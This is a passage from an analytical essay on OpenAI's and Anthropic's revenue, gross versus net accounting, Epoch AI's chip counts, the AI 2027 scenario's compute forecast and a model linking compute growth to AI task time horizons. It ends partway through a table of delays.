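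The fall from 7.5x to 6.5x may be too large. If partners kept only 6–10% of Anthropic's revenue, as a source told Axios, net growth would be about 7x. OpenAI also stopped receiving any share of Microsoft's sales of its models after the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, according to Epoch AI. Sacra estimates that those sales were about $12.5 billion a year in February, of which OpenAI booked $2.5 billion. Losing that $2.5 billion would cut OpenAI's reported revenue by a tenth even if it kept every customer, and may help explain why its run rate was flat in the spring. If Microsoft's payments are also left out of the figure for the start of 2026, net growth is about 7.3x, almost the published rate.

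OpenAI's net figure still included the share of revenue it was paying Microsoft in early 2026, which was 20% according to The Decoder. A forecaster who wants to know what is left for chips should subtract that payment. But a constant share like this inflates only the level of revenue, not its growth rate.

Adding the wrong OpenAI figure as the next point in the series would do much more damage. With the grossed-up $70 billion from Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, the two companies' September total would be $141 billion, 34% more than in August. With the net $50 billion, the increase would be only 15%.

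Later figures suggest that the burst is fading. At the end of October, Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion and OpenAI's was about $50 billion, totaling $131 billion. Growth since the August total has been 2.4x to 2.9x a year, depending on whether that total describes the end of July or the middle of August. This is only a short period, and growth also slowed in late 2025 before picking up again. OpenAI's growth stalled, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected Anthropic's growth to recover in the fourth quarter, and its October figure suggests that it has.

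### Counting the chips

A forecaster who doubts the revenue figures can look at how much hardware the industry has bought. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales from revenue and prices. It estimates the number of Google's chips by dividing its estimate of what Google pays its supplier, Broadcom, by an estimated price per chip, which it calculates from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Amazon has disclosed some of its chip numbers, and Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates for Huawei.

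Because AI chips differ in speed, Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's speed as a multiple of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives a world total of more than 15 million, and a later estimate puts it at about 20 million at the end of 2025. *AI in 2030* projected that the installed total would grow 2.3x a year, but it tripled in 2025.

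If the chips are delivered, supplier financing can inflate Epoch AI's estimate of their number only by raising the price. Suppose an investment from Nvidia makes a company willing to pay $36,000 per chip instead of $30,000, and it buys 1,000 chips. If Epoch AI still assumed a price of $30,000, it would divide the $36 million spent by that price and estimate 1,200 chips.

However, Nvidia can book a sale when a server maker takes the chips, long before a data center installs them and switches them on. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if this delay is three months, but only 12 million if it is six. The delay therefore affects estimates of running computing power more than circular financing plausibly could.

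Epoch AI also estimates how much computing capacity each developer uses. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, based on the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A second method, which divides OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices, gives 1.64 million. The two estimates are close, and neither uses OpenAI's revenue.

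The evidence for Anthropic is worse. Its 1.4 GW at the end of 2025 comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and a rival is hardly a neutral source. Epoch AI converts it into 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 0.84 million to 1.72 million. For 2024 it had only reported cloud spending to go on. It estimated that Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year by December and paying $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour:

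$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) = about 209,000 H100-equivalents.

The difference between gross and net accounting also affects these counts. Epoch AI includes the chips that cloud companies use to serve Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for them and books all the revenue. It leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models, which would raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%. Adding the two companies' capacity therefore mixes two definitions, just as adding their revenue does.

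The chip counts are good evidence that AI spending has bought real hardware, and they can also help catch a wildly wrong revenue figure. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers and had a run rate of about $21 billion, or roughly $24,000 for each H100-equivalent that served them. Renting one long-term then cost about $11,000 to $14,000 a year. A reported run rate of $60 billion would have implied revenue of five or six times the rent, which is hard to believe. But $25 billion would have seemed plausible, so this check could not have caught an error the size of the usual accounting differences.

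A count of chips also can't show whether customers will keep paying for them, because it includes idle chips as well as busy ones. Epoch AI has to put many chips in an "Other" category, without a full breakdown of who owns them. The best check on its Nvidia estimate is Jensen Huang's sales totals, but both those totals and the revenue figures come from Nvidia. If Nvidia's accounts were wrong, the totals might be wrong too.

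### If revenue grew half as fast

Revenue that triples every year grows by 200% a year. Half of that is 100%, which means revenue doubles every year. That is slower than any growth rate in the combined series, but not far below the pace since August 2026.

The revenue claim in *AI in 2030* would easily hold. If the two companies' revenue had tripled each year from the start of 2025, it would have reached $39 billion in August 2026, but it was $105 billion. If it only doubled each year from then on, it would stay above the original trend until early 2029 and reach about $1.1 trillion at the start of 2030, compared with $1.6 trillion on the original trend.

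The test of whether one developer could afford the 2030 cluster is harder to pass. If Anthropic's revenue tripled each year from $81 billion in October 2026, it would reach the necessary $470 billion in mid-2028. If it doubled each year, it would reach that level in the spring of 2029, and if it grew 30% a year, like a mature technology company's, in 2033.

The answer also depends on when each piece of capacity is due. *AI in 2030* describes the next generation of clusters as already "priced in" for 2028. The evidence at the time was mostly companies' spending plans, the clusters of more than 100,000 chips they had built, and the larger ones they were building. The evidence is now much stronger, because Oracle has raised the money for its contract with OpenAI and, according to Rijo, Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for compute. Suppliers will probably finish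 most of the capacity due by the end of 2027 even if revenue growth halves immediately.

But OpenAI and Anthropic might struggle to pay for it. If OpenAI had 12 GW at the end of 2027, renting it at Oracle's price would cost about $160 billion a year. Revenue that doubled from $50 billion would be only slightly above $100 billion by then. Investors would have to cover the difference, or OpenAI would have to give up capacity that others could rent.

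Anthropic's recent accounts show how much slower revenue growth can hurt a company that has ordered compute in advance. Zinner reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute in the first half of 2025. A year later, it spent 55% of its revenue on compute, because revenue had grown 14-fold, faster than compute costs. If revenue had grown only sevenfold, the same compute would have cost about 110% of revenue.

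Anthropic does have a large cushion. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion left of the $141 billion it had raised. But *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie another $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Broadcom's notes help pay Anthropic's chip rent, and their 9% interest is added to the debt instead of paid in cash. This helps Anthropic through a short slowdown but makes a long one more expensive, because $42 billion of such debt would grow to about $65 billion after five years.

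Slower revenue growth would reduce capacity that nobody has ordered yet much more than capacity already on order. Suppose developers keep spending the same share of revenue on compute and each dollar buys 1.3x as much compute every year, in line with the long-run trend. If revenue triples each year, compute grows 3.9x a year, close to the recent trend; if revenue doubles, compute grows 2.6x. If all the capacity planned through the end of 2027 arrives and the slower rate applies after that, developers would have 44% of the projected compute at the start of 2030 and would reach the projected level about ten months late. If the slower rate applied from the start of 2027, they would have 30% and be about 15 months late.

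These estimates assume that investors react in proportion to revenue, but investors may not. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the five largest cloud companies' capex would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies would then have to borrow or draw down savings to keep expanding, and if revenue growth halved, lenders could cut back by much more than half. In an August case study of Anthropic, however, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to compute growth.

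The last two years of the projection are doubtful even if revenue keeps tripling. OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share. In Epoch AI's example, two companies that together start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year, while the world total triples, would use about 80% of the total within five years. After that, 4x growth would require the industry to more than double its capex every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

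Overstated revenue would distort the projection of a 10²⁹ FLOP training run less than the projection of total AI compute. When Epoch AI wrote *AI in 2030*, a leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute, so developers short of money could still do the largest run by giving it a bigger share. They would have to run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers, and running fewer experiments could slow the improvement of models. If revenue grew at half the rate in *AI in 2030*, a run of that size by the end of 2030 still seems more likely than not, but the world would have less than half of the projected AI compute.

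## Revenue and spending in the AI 2027 scenario

Epoch AI's projections extend existing trends to 2030. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes much faster progress. In its scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research and has AI far beyond human ability by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to match humans in every area, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

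OpenBrain could do this only with a vast amount of compute. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) expects the leading AI company's compute to grow 40-fold by the end of 2027. That estimate uses both capex and revenue figures, but neither determines how many chips the world makes.

### From factories to one company's compute

Dean starts with chip production, where the scarcest steps are advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the manufacture of fast memory. Suppliers might double their capacity for both every year, but newer chips are harder to make, which cuts the growth in output to about 1.65x. The amount of work a chip does for its size also grows about 1.35x a year. Dean multiplies the two to estimate that the world's stock of AI compute grows about 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

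The leading company also takes a growing share of that stock. Dean uses OpenAI as the model and expects its share to rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to as much as 20% three years later, or about 1.5x a year. The company's compute therefore grows by

2.25 × 1.5 = 3.4x a year.

Dean estimates that OpenAI had about 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Three years of such growth would give it about 18 million.

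Dean uses financial figures to help estimate each company's share of the chips. For 2025, Dean takes five companies' announced spending, estimates how much will go to AI servers, and divides that amount by a price of $20,000 to $23,000 per H100-equivalent.

| Company | Announced for 2025 | Spent on AI servers | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80 billion | $56 billion | 2.4 million |
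| Amazon | $100 billion | $48 billion | 2.2 million |
| Google | $75 billion | $44 billion | 2.2 million |
| Meta | $65 billion | $35 billion | 1.6 million |
| xAI | About $30 billion, all for servers | $30 billion | 1.3 million |

If Microsoft had announced more than it later spent, this method would overestimate its chips but not change the world total. The figures for the five companies do look somewhat high. Together they would get 9.7 million (about 88%) of the 11 million H100-equivalents that Dean expected factories to make in 2025, up from about 65% of production the year before. That would leave only 1.3 million for Oracle, CoreWeave, China and everyone else.

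No budgets had been announced for 2026 and 2027, so Dean relies on judgments about which companies will earn enough to keep buying chips. Meta's share of the world's chips falls from 12% to 9% because its mostly free models bring in too little revenue. OpenBrain, the leading company, reaches a revenue run rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026, starts building its own data centers, and spends about $90 billion on 6% of the world's AI compute. No formula connects revenue to compute share, so it is impossible to calculate exactly how much compute OpenBrain would lose if its revenue were, say, 20% lower.

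### Could OpenBrain pay?

Dean gives these projections for the leading company, in billions of dollars:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4 | 14 | 45 | 140 |
| Compute cost | 6 | 16 | 40 | 100 |

The revenue row extends OpenAI's growth from $1 billion in 2023 to $4 billion in 2024, on the assumption that growth gradually slows to a little over 3x a year. The cost row comes from the compute projection. If compute grows 3.4x a year and each dollar buys 1.4x as much compute each year, spending has to grow about 2.4x a year. The scenario therefore uses revenue to check whether the company could afford the projected compute, not to calculate the projection.

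The scenario passes that check with some room to spare. From 2025 to 2027, revenue totals $199 billion and compute costs $156 billion. (Another table in the supplement gives compute costs of $12.5 billion, $30 billion and $120 billion, which add up to $162.5 billion.) If revenue were half as high, investors would have to provide $57 billion for compute, plus whatever the company needed for salaries and its own data centers. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single month in 2026, though $57 billion would have sounded like a lot in April 2025.

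A less obvious problem with the 2027 projection is that OpenBrain's revenue per H100-equivalent serving customers would have to nearly double, from about $40,000 to $78,000. OpenBrain keeps more and more of its compute for research, so the compute that serves customers grows only about 1.6x that year while revenue triples. OpenAI's revenue by the same measure was roughly $24,000 at the end of 2025.

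The revenue row is also hard to reconcile with the scenario's run rates, which were $18 billion for the end of 2025 and $55 billion for the end of 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). A company whose run rate grew smoothly from one to the other would book about $33 billion in 2026, not the $45 billion in the row. The row is therefore about a third too high as a target for checking the scenario against recognized revenue.

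### The case for $100 billion by mid-2027

FutureSearch, which contributed to *AI 2027*, supplied the argument for such fast growth. Its *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* notes that the record time for a company to reach $100 billion of annualized revenue has been falling by 40% per decade. Dean adds that going from $1 billion to $100 billion in four years would be the fastest ever, but in line with the trend. This is weak evidence about OpenAI, because a trend in records suggests that some company will eventually grow that fast, but doesn't show which one or when.

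The more useful part of the argument breaks OpenAI's revenue down by source, in billions of dollars a year:

| Source | Early 2025 | Mid-2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 3.8 | 14.5 | 3.8x |
| Business software that assists workers | 2.3 | 17.4 | 7.6x |
| Agents that do a worker's job | 0.5 | 62.6 | 125x |
| Total | 6.6 | 94.5 | 14.3x |

FutureSearch considered agents the only way to reach $100 billion in revenue in time. Agents would have to supply two-thirds of that amount, because FutureSearch's figures for other sources add up to only $32 billion. It expected companies to pay a substantial part of a salary for an AI that could replace an assistant, a customer-service worker, an analyst, a programmer or a researcher.

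This makes the revenue forecast depend on the capability forecast, so it is not independent evidence for the rest of the scenario.

FutureSearch also claimed only that $100 billion was plausible. A run rate of $100 billion in mid-2027, growing at the scenario's pace, would produce about $105 billion of booked revenue that year, a quarter less than the $140 billion in Dean's table.

### Objections in 2025

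An online critique from 2025, *Comments on "AI 2027"*, called the revenue forecast implausible. OpenAI expected its revenue to pass $125 billion only in 2029, two years after OpenBrain reaches $140 billion in the scenario. The critic found that FutureSearch had estimated 27 million paying subscribers for April 2025, when OpenAI had 20 million. FutureSearch also seemed to assume that OpenAI would have a near-monopoly on agents, although OpenAI had no great technical lead and selling to businesses is harder than signing up consumers.

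The critic's larger worry was funding. If one company's research spending kept growing 2.6x a year, it would reach $183 billion in 2028, more than all the venture capital invested in business software worldwide in 2024. The critic argued that investors want profits and would not fund this at a company that had never made any. Spending would then collapse, and AI that missed the boom by a year might not arrive until the mid-2030s. One of the scenario's authors replied that spending was unlikely to fall so steeply, because AI that came close to human level in 2027 would bring in revenue and keep investors interested.

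Another objection to Dean's method is that two data points are a poor basis for a trend, since growth from $1 billion to $4 billion is consistent with almost any later path.

The supplement contains two answers to these objections. It uses OpenAI to illustrate whichever company is in the lead, and it assumes the rapid progress in capabilities that the scenario describes. The first matters a lot because the leader among several companies is likelier to meet a forecast than any one company picked in advance. But the critic had a point, since FutureSearch's argument was explicitly about OpenAI. The assumption about capabilities is reasonable for a scenario, but it makes the revenue forecast hard to prove wrong, because any shortfall could have been blamed on slow progress in AI.

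### What the companies earned

Revenue was at least as high as the scenario projected. The table below compares the scenario with OpenAI and Anthropic, in billions of dollars. OpenAI's latest run rate is for November 2026, and Anthropic's is for October. The 2026 revenue figures assume that neither run rate changes before the end of December. OpenAI's gross figures and Anthropic's net figures use the same conversions as before.

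| | Scenario | OpenAI, net | OpenAI, gross | Anthropic, net | Anthropic, gross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized revenue, 2025 | 14 | 13.1 | 18 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Run rate, end of 2025 | 18 | 20 | 27–28 | 8.3 | 9 |
| Recognized revenue, 2026 | 45 | 34 | 47–48 | 44–49 | 53 |
| Latest run rate | 46 (October), 50 (November) | 50 | 68–70 | 67–75 | 81 |

Whether AI 2027 predicted too much or too little revenue for 2025 depends on how revenue is measured. OpenAI, then the leading AI company, had 7% less revenue that year than the scenario predicted, but its run rate was higher than predicted, by 11% under the net method and by more than 50% under the gross method. The net method is fairer because the projection started from OpenAI's own figures. The gap between the lowest and highest of these results equals about five months of growth at the scenario's rate.

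By 2026 Anthropic had taken the lead, and the choice between net and gross accounting matters less. Its run rate passed the scenario's year-end figure of $55 billion by the end of July. Its recognized revenue for the year should be close to the scenario's $45 billion target under net accounting and above it under gross accounting. It should be well above the $33 billion that fits the scenario's run rates under either method.

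OpenAI by itself appears to be 24% behind on recognized revenue for 2026, but it is slightly ahead of the $33 billion figure, and its run rate in November was almost exactly on a smooth path to $55 billion. The forecast has been remarkably good so far for OpenAI, the company it was modeled on.

The critic was right that OpenAI would not be the only company with agents. But OpenAI's forecast was far too low to be a good benchmark. Growth at a constant rate from $3.7 billion in 2024 to the forecast $125 billion in 2029 would put revenue at about $15 billion in 2026, less than half of what OpenAI is likely to report, although OpenAI may have expected faster growth in the early years. Investors have also provided much more money than the critic thought possible, though OpenAI has recently had to lower its fundraising target.

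FutureSearch was right that agents would be important, but wrong about how customers would pay for them. It had ruled out major growth from API sales, in which programmers use a model directly and pay by usage. Yet most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage, and coding agents account for much of that usage.

The hardest part of the forecast is still ahead. To reach a run rate of $100 billion by the end of June 2027, Anthropic needs to grow only 37% a year from its October level, while OpenAI needs to grow 3.3x a year. To bring in $140 billion of revenue in 2027, Anthropic would have to grow about 2.2x a year and OpenAI almost fivefold.

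### How much revenue helped the scenario's grade

AI 2027 has been graded twice by its authors. They estimate how fast each predicted quantity is moving as a percentage of the scenario's pace, then average the results by category. In February 2026, the overall pace was about 65%.

Revenue raised the overall pace of 65%. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, the authors explained that their 80% score for company finances was the average of revenue and valuation. Valuation scored only 44%, so revenue must have scored about 116%. If the grading had five equally weighted categories, scoring company finances on valuation alone would lower the overall pace to 58%. The authors also averaged all 15 predictions, which gave 75%. If revenue was one of the 15, dropping it would lower that average to 72%.

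In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised their estimate of the overall pace to roughly 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the increase came from a change in method. They removed some old predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, when progress on the main coding benchmark had been surprisingly slow.

Revenue was further ahead by then. At the end of July, 16 months after the scenario begins, Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion, a level the scenario reaches after about 23 months. That is about 140% of the scenario's pace, or 130–138% if Anthropic's revenue is counted net. Valuation had roughly caught up with the scenario by the spring. With five categories, revenue would add about 4 percentage points to the overall pace, and counting it net instead of gross would change the overall pace by about 1 point.

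Leaving revenue out of the August grading would delay the predicted arrival of an Automated Coder by only about two months. AI Futures Project calculates that progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would bring one in mid-2027 and progress at 60% in early 2028, a difference of about two weeks per percentage point.

The lowest score in February, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. The authors attribute this mostly to having overestimated the speedup at the start of the scenario. They think it has since grown about as fast as they predicted, but from a lower level.

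Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) have since become much more confident in fast progress, for reasons other than revenue. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* relies mainly on an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. They calculate that AI's contribution to this speedup is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

### The compute forecast without the revenue

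Suppose that the leading company's revenue gave no reason to expect its share of the world's compute to rise. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the world total, close to what the scenario expected. If its share stayed at 9%, the projections would change as follows:

| Projection | With rising revenue | With a constant share |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI compute, end of 2027 | 100 million H100-equivalents | 100 million |
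| Division of chips among owners in 2025 | Based on announced capex | The same |
| Leading company's share, end of 2027 | 15–20% | 9% |
| Leading company's compute, end of 2027 | 15–20 million H100-equivalents | 9 million |
| Growth in its compute after 2025 | 3.4x a year | 2.25x a year |

The leading company would reach the scenario's level of compute 8 to 12 months late. It probably could not afford the $90 billion for its own data centers and would have to rent. If it divided its compute as it does in the scenario, its training runs in late 2027 would be about half as large, and it could run only half as many AI researchers at once. It could avoid either reduction by using chips that would otherwise serve customers, but that would reduce its revenue further.

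How the company divides its compute depends on the scenario's assumptions about capabilities, regardless of revenue. Dean says the estimates of world compute supply and how it is divided among companies are largely independent of the scenario, while the later estimates of how compute is used depend on it much more.

Compute can fall short of the scenario even when revenue exceeds it. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $22 billion a year on compute, compared with $40 billion for the leading company in the scenario. The largest training runs also fell behind the scenario while revenue was ahead. In February 2026, AI Futures Project guessed, though it was very unsure, that no company had yet done a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which was released a year earlier.

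Faster growth in the world's supply of chips could make up for a constant share. Epoch AI estimates that the supply grows 3.3x a year, rather than 2.25x. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 would grow to about 218 million in two years. A 9% share would be almost 20 million, the top of the scenario's range.

At Dean's price of $15,000 per H100-equivalent, the chips added in 2027 alone would cost about $2.3 trillion, more than twice the supplement's forecast for worldwide spending on AI data centers that year. Even the supplement's slower growth requires $1 trillion. Its limits on packaging and memory show how many chips factories could make, but suppliers will expand those factories only if they expect customers to be able to pay.

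## A forecast of AI abilities if compute growth slows

If disappointing revenue leaves a leading AI company with half the compute it expected, a forecaster must still estimate the effect on its models. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) propose that if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. When they applied this rule to OpenAI's spending plan, their forecasts for some milestones moved back by years.

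### Time horizons

METR gives AI systems software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same work. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If it completes half of the tasks that take people two hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours. Its 80% time horizon is shorter, because models are more reliable on short tasks.

From 2019 to 2025, the 50% time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months, which is growth of 3.3x a year. OpenAI's research compute, which covers training and experiments but not serving customers, grew at a similar rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimated this compute from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data, partly guessing which chips OpenAI used and what it paid for them.

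### Why time horizon would follow compute

The model starts from effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by A, the gain from better algorithms. An algorithm that needs half as much compute for the same result doubles A. Time horizon, Y, depends only on the product:

Y = F(A × C).

Algorithms improve when researchers run experiments, which use an amount of compute E. But the best ideas tend to come first, so each advance makes the next one harder. Whitfill and colleagues describe this with a standard equation from the economics of research:

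growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β.

Here λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose E grows steadily. If algorithms improve so fast that A^β outgrows E^λ, the right-hand side shrinks and progress slows. If they improve too slowly, it rises and progress speeds up. Progress therefore settles at the rate where A^β and E^λ grow equally fast:

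growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

With compute growing as quickly as it has been, half of any gap from this rate closes within months.

These growth rates are logarithmic, so half of 4x a year is 2x a year, because two doublings make a quadrupling. The growth rate of A × C is therefore the sum of the growth rates of A and C. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, both grow at the same rate g, and effective compute grows at (1 + λ/β) × g.

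To get from effective compute to time horizon, let ε be the percentage by which time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been constant too. If it stays constant, a forecaster doesn't need to know ε, λ or β separately:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth.

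The forecast's weak point is that steady growth in both compute and time horizons does not show that one caused the other. The number of researchers also grew steadily over those years, and a model based on staff alone might have fitted the past just as well. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues account for both compute and researchers. Using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has grown 1.6x a year, they find that halving compute growth would cut time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If the company also hired more slowly, which seems likely when money is short, the cut would be closer to 50%.

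### The test on Llama and Qwen

If ε is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated Qwen's time horizons from its scores on other benchmarks and measured Llama's on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

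Whitfill and colleagues fitted one slope to 30 data points, letting each combination of model family and benchmark start from its own level. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for those different levels (R² = 0.906). The largest models did a little worse than the line predicted, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same data. The biggest model would then have had too little data for its size and wasted some of its compute. After they adjusted for this, R² rose to 0.949. The adjusted slope is about 0.45, which means that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

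This is decent evidence that time horizon rises predictably with training compute, at least across the four orders of magnitude that the models cover. But it comes from only two families, and the models within each family use the same algorithms, so it doesn't show how algorithms improve. About half of the growth in effective compute comes from algorithms, so the test doesn't check the more doubtful half of the theory.

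Extra compute may also help less and less as it grows. A curve that allows for this fits the results slightly better than a straight line, with an R² of 0.972. Under that curve, a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI that can complete one-week tasks at 50% reliability by seven years, compared with two under the straight line.

### A delay that comes from OpenAI's plan

Whitfill and colleagues based their projection of compute growth on OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025 in "OpenAI's $350 billion computing cost problem". They converted dollars to compute by assuming that the amount of compute each dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. In the resulting projection, compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

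If compute growth slows as forecast, AI would be able to do one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would be able to do them seven years later than if the trend continued. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

The delay comes entirely from OpenAI's plan, because the equation would extend the old trend if compute kept growing at its past rate. But the plan is an internal forecast of the company's own spending, leaked to the press and made when its revenue run rate was a small fraction of today's.

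The last year of the plan, five years away, matters most because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute growth stays at the 2029–2030 rate from then on. For example, a hypothetical plan might spend $100 billion in 2029 and $120 billion in 2030. If each dollar buys 1.3x as much compute as the year before, compute grows 1.56x in 2030. If the 2030 budget were 17% higher, at $140 billion, compute would grow 1.82x instead, and time horizon would grow 35% faster in 2030 and every year after it.

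Multiplying every year's spending by the same factor would have no such effect, because growth rates would stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues call their scenario primarily illustrative and have released a web tool that converts any other spending path into time horizons.

### How OpenAI's projections changed

OpenAI has revised its plans several times since the paper appeared. It had said it was committed to spending more than $1.4 trillion on infrastructure in the coming years. In February 2026 it told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030, when it expected annual revenue of more than $280 billion, according to Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*. The cut is smaller than the two totals suggest, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in November 2025 that the $1.4 trillion covered about eight years, or three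 years beyond 2030.

The projection rose again in July, by 25%, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that a presentation OpenAI prepared that month for a computing deal projected about $856 billion for compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 and revenue of $350 billion in 2030. Stan warns that the February figure may not have included all of the same infrastructure.

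The planned spending has grown faster than the revenue meant to pay for it. OpenAI expected revenue of roughly $36 billion in 2026. If revenue climbed smoothly to $280 billion in 2030, it would total about $640 billion over the five years, slightly more than the earlier $600 billion compute bill. If it climbed to $350 billion instead, it would total about $760 billion, almost $100 billion less than the new compute bill. OpenAI would also have to pay its staff and cover its other expenses. The July presentation shows OpenAI spending $278 billion more cash than it brings in over the period, $27 billion less than it projected in May. Stan's explanation is that partners will finance much of the construction.

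Contracts cover only part of OpenAI's plan. In *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, 杨 (2026) reports that an analyst at the research firm Bernstein added up OpenAI's disclosed computing deals and got $614 billion of spending by 2030, with a peak of $184 billion in 2031. The $614 billion is $242 billion less than the July total, even though the analyst assumed that every project would go ahead on schedule. OpenAI still has years to decide whether to sign more deals.

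A forecast of time horizon depends on how fast the spending grows. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. From that starting point, spending would have to grow about 1.45x a year to total $600 billion over five years, or about 1.65x a year to total $856 billion. Both rates are far below the threefold increase that OpenAI planned for 2026 alone. If OpenAI spends more of the money in the early years, growth will have to slow even more sharply later.

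### What the companies spent in 2026

Anthropic's spending is better documented. Its compute and infrastructure costs were $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI reports that it spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Even if spending stayed flat in the fourth quarter, the year's total would be almost $29 billion, more than four times the 2025 total.

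OpenAI has not published a total for 2026, but its reported revenue and losses suggest that Brockman's $50 billion figure was realistic. In the third quarter it had $10 billion of revenue (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*) and an operating loss of $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), so its costs were about $21 billion. A quarter of Brockman's figure is $12.5 billion, or 60% of those costs, which is plausible for a company whose biggest expense is compute. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year, so the true total could be higher.

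Compute spending roughly tripled or quadrupled at both companies in 2026. This isn't evidence against the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues projected, because OpenAI's plan put that slowdown around 2028.

However, spending is a poor measure of compute this year. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors $5 billion of its third-quarter costs went on short-term capacity, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity it orders years ahead. By May 2026 the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% across the industry, according to Epoch AI. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that a dollar would keep buying more compute, but at these rental prices it bought less. Applying their method to 2026 spending would therefore overestimate how much compute the companies gained.

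Only research compute counts in the model. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at about $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving customers. If a larger share of its chips now serves customers, its research compute has grown more slowly than its total compute spending. Strong sales could even slow research for a while if a company is short of chips and gives paying customers priority.

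### If revenue disappoints

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the best model today has a 50% time horizon of 20 hours. A working month of four 40-hour weeks is 160 hours, so the time horizon has to double three times to reach one-month tasks. At seven months per doubling, that takes 21 months.

If revenue growth drops from 3x a year to about 1.5x, and companies keep spending the same share of revenue on compute, compute growth would fall from about 4x a year to 2x. This assumes that each dollar buys 1.3x as much compute as it did the year before. Compute would then double about once a year instead of twice, so each doubling of the time horizon would take 14 months instead of 7. AI would reach one-month tasks in 42 months, 21 months later than without the slowdown.

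The next table repeats the calculation for other rates of compute growth. The last two rows assume that OpenAI's spending grows steadily from $50 billion in 2026 to reach each of its projected totals.

| From now on | Compute growth per year | Months per doubling | Months until one-month tasks | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The past rate continues | 4x | 7 | 21 | 0 |
| Revenue doubles each year instead of tripling | 2.6x | 10 | 30 | 9 |
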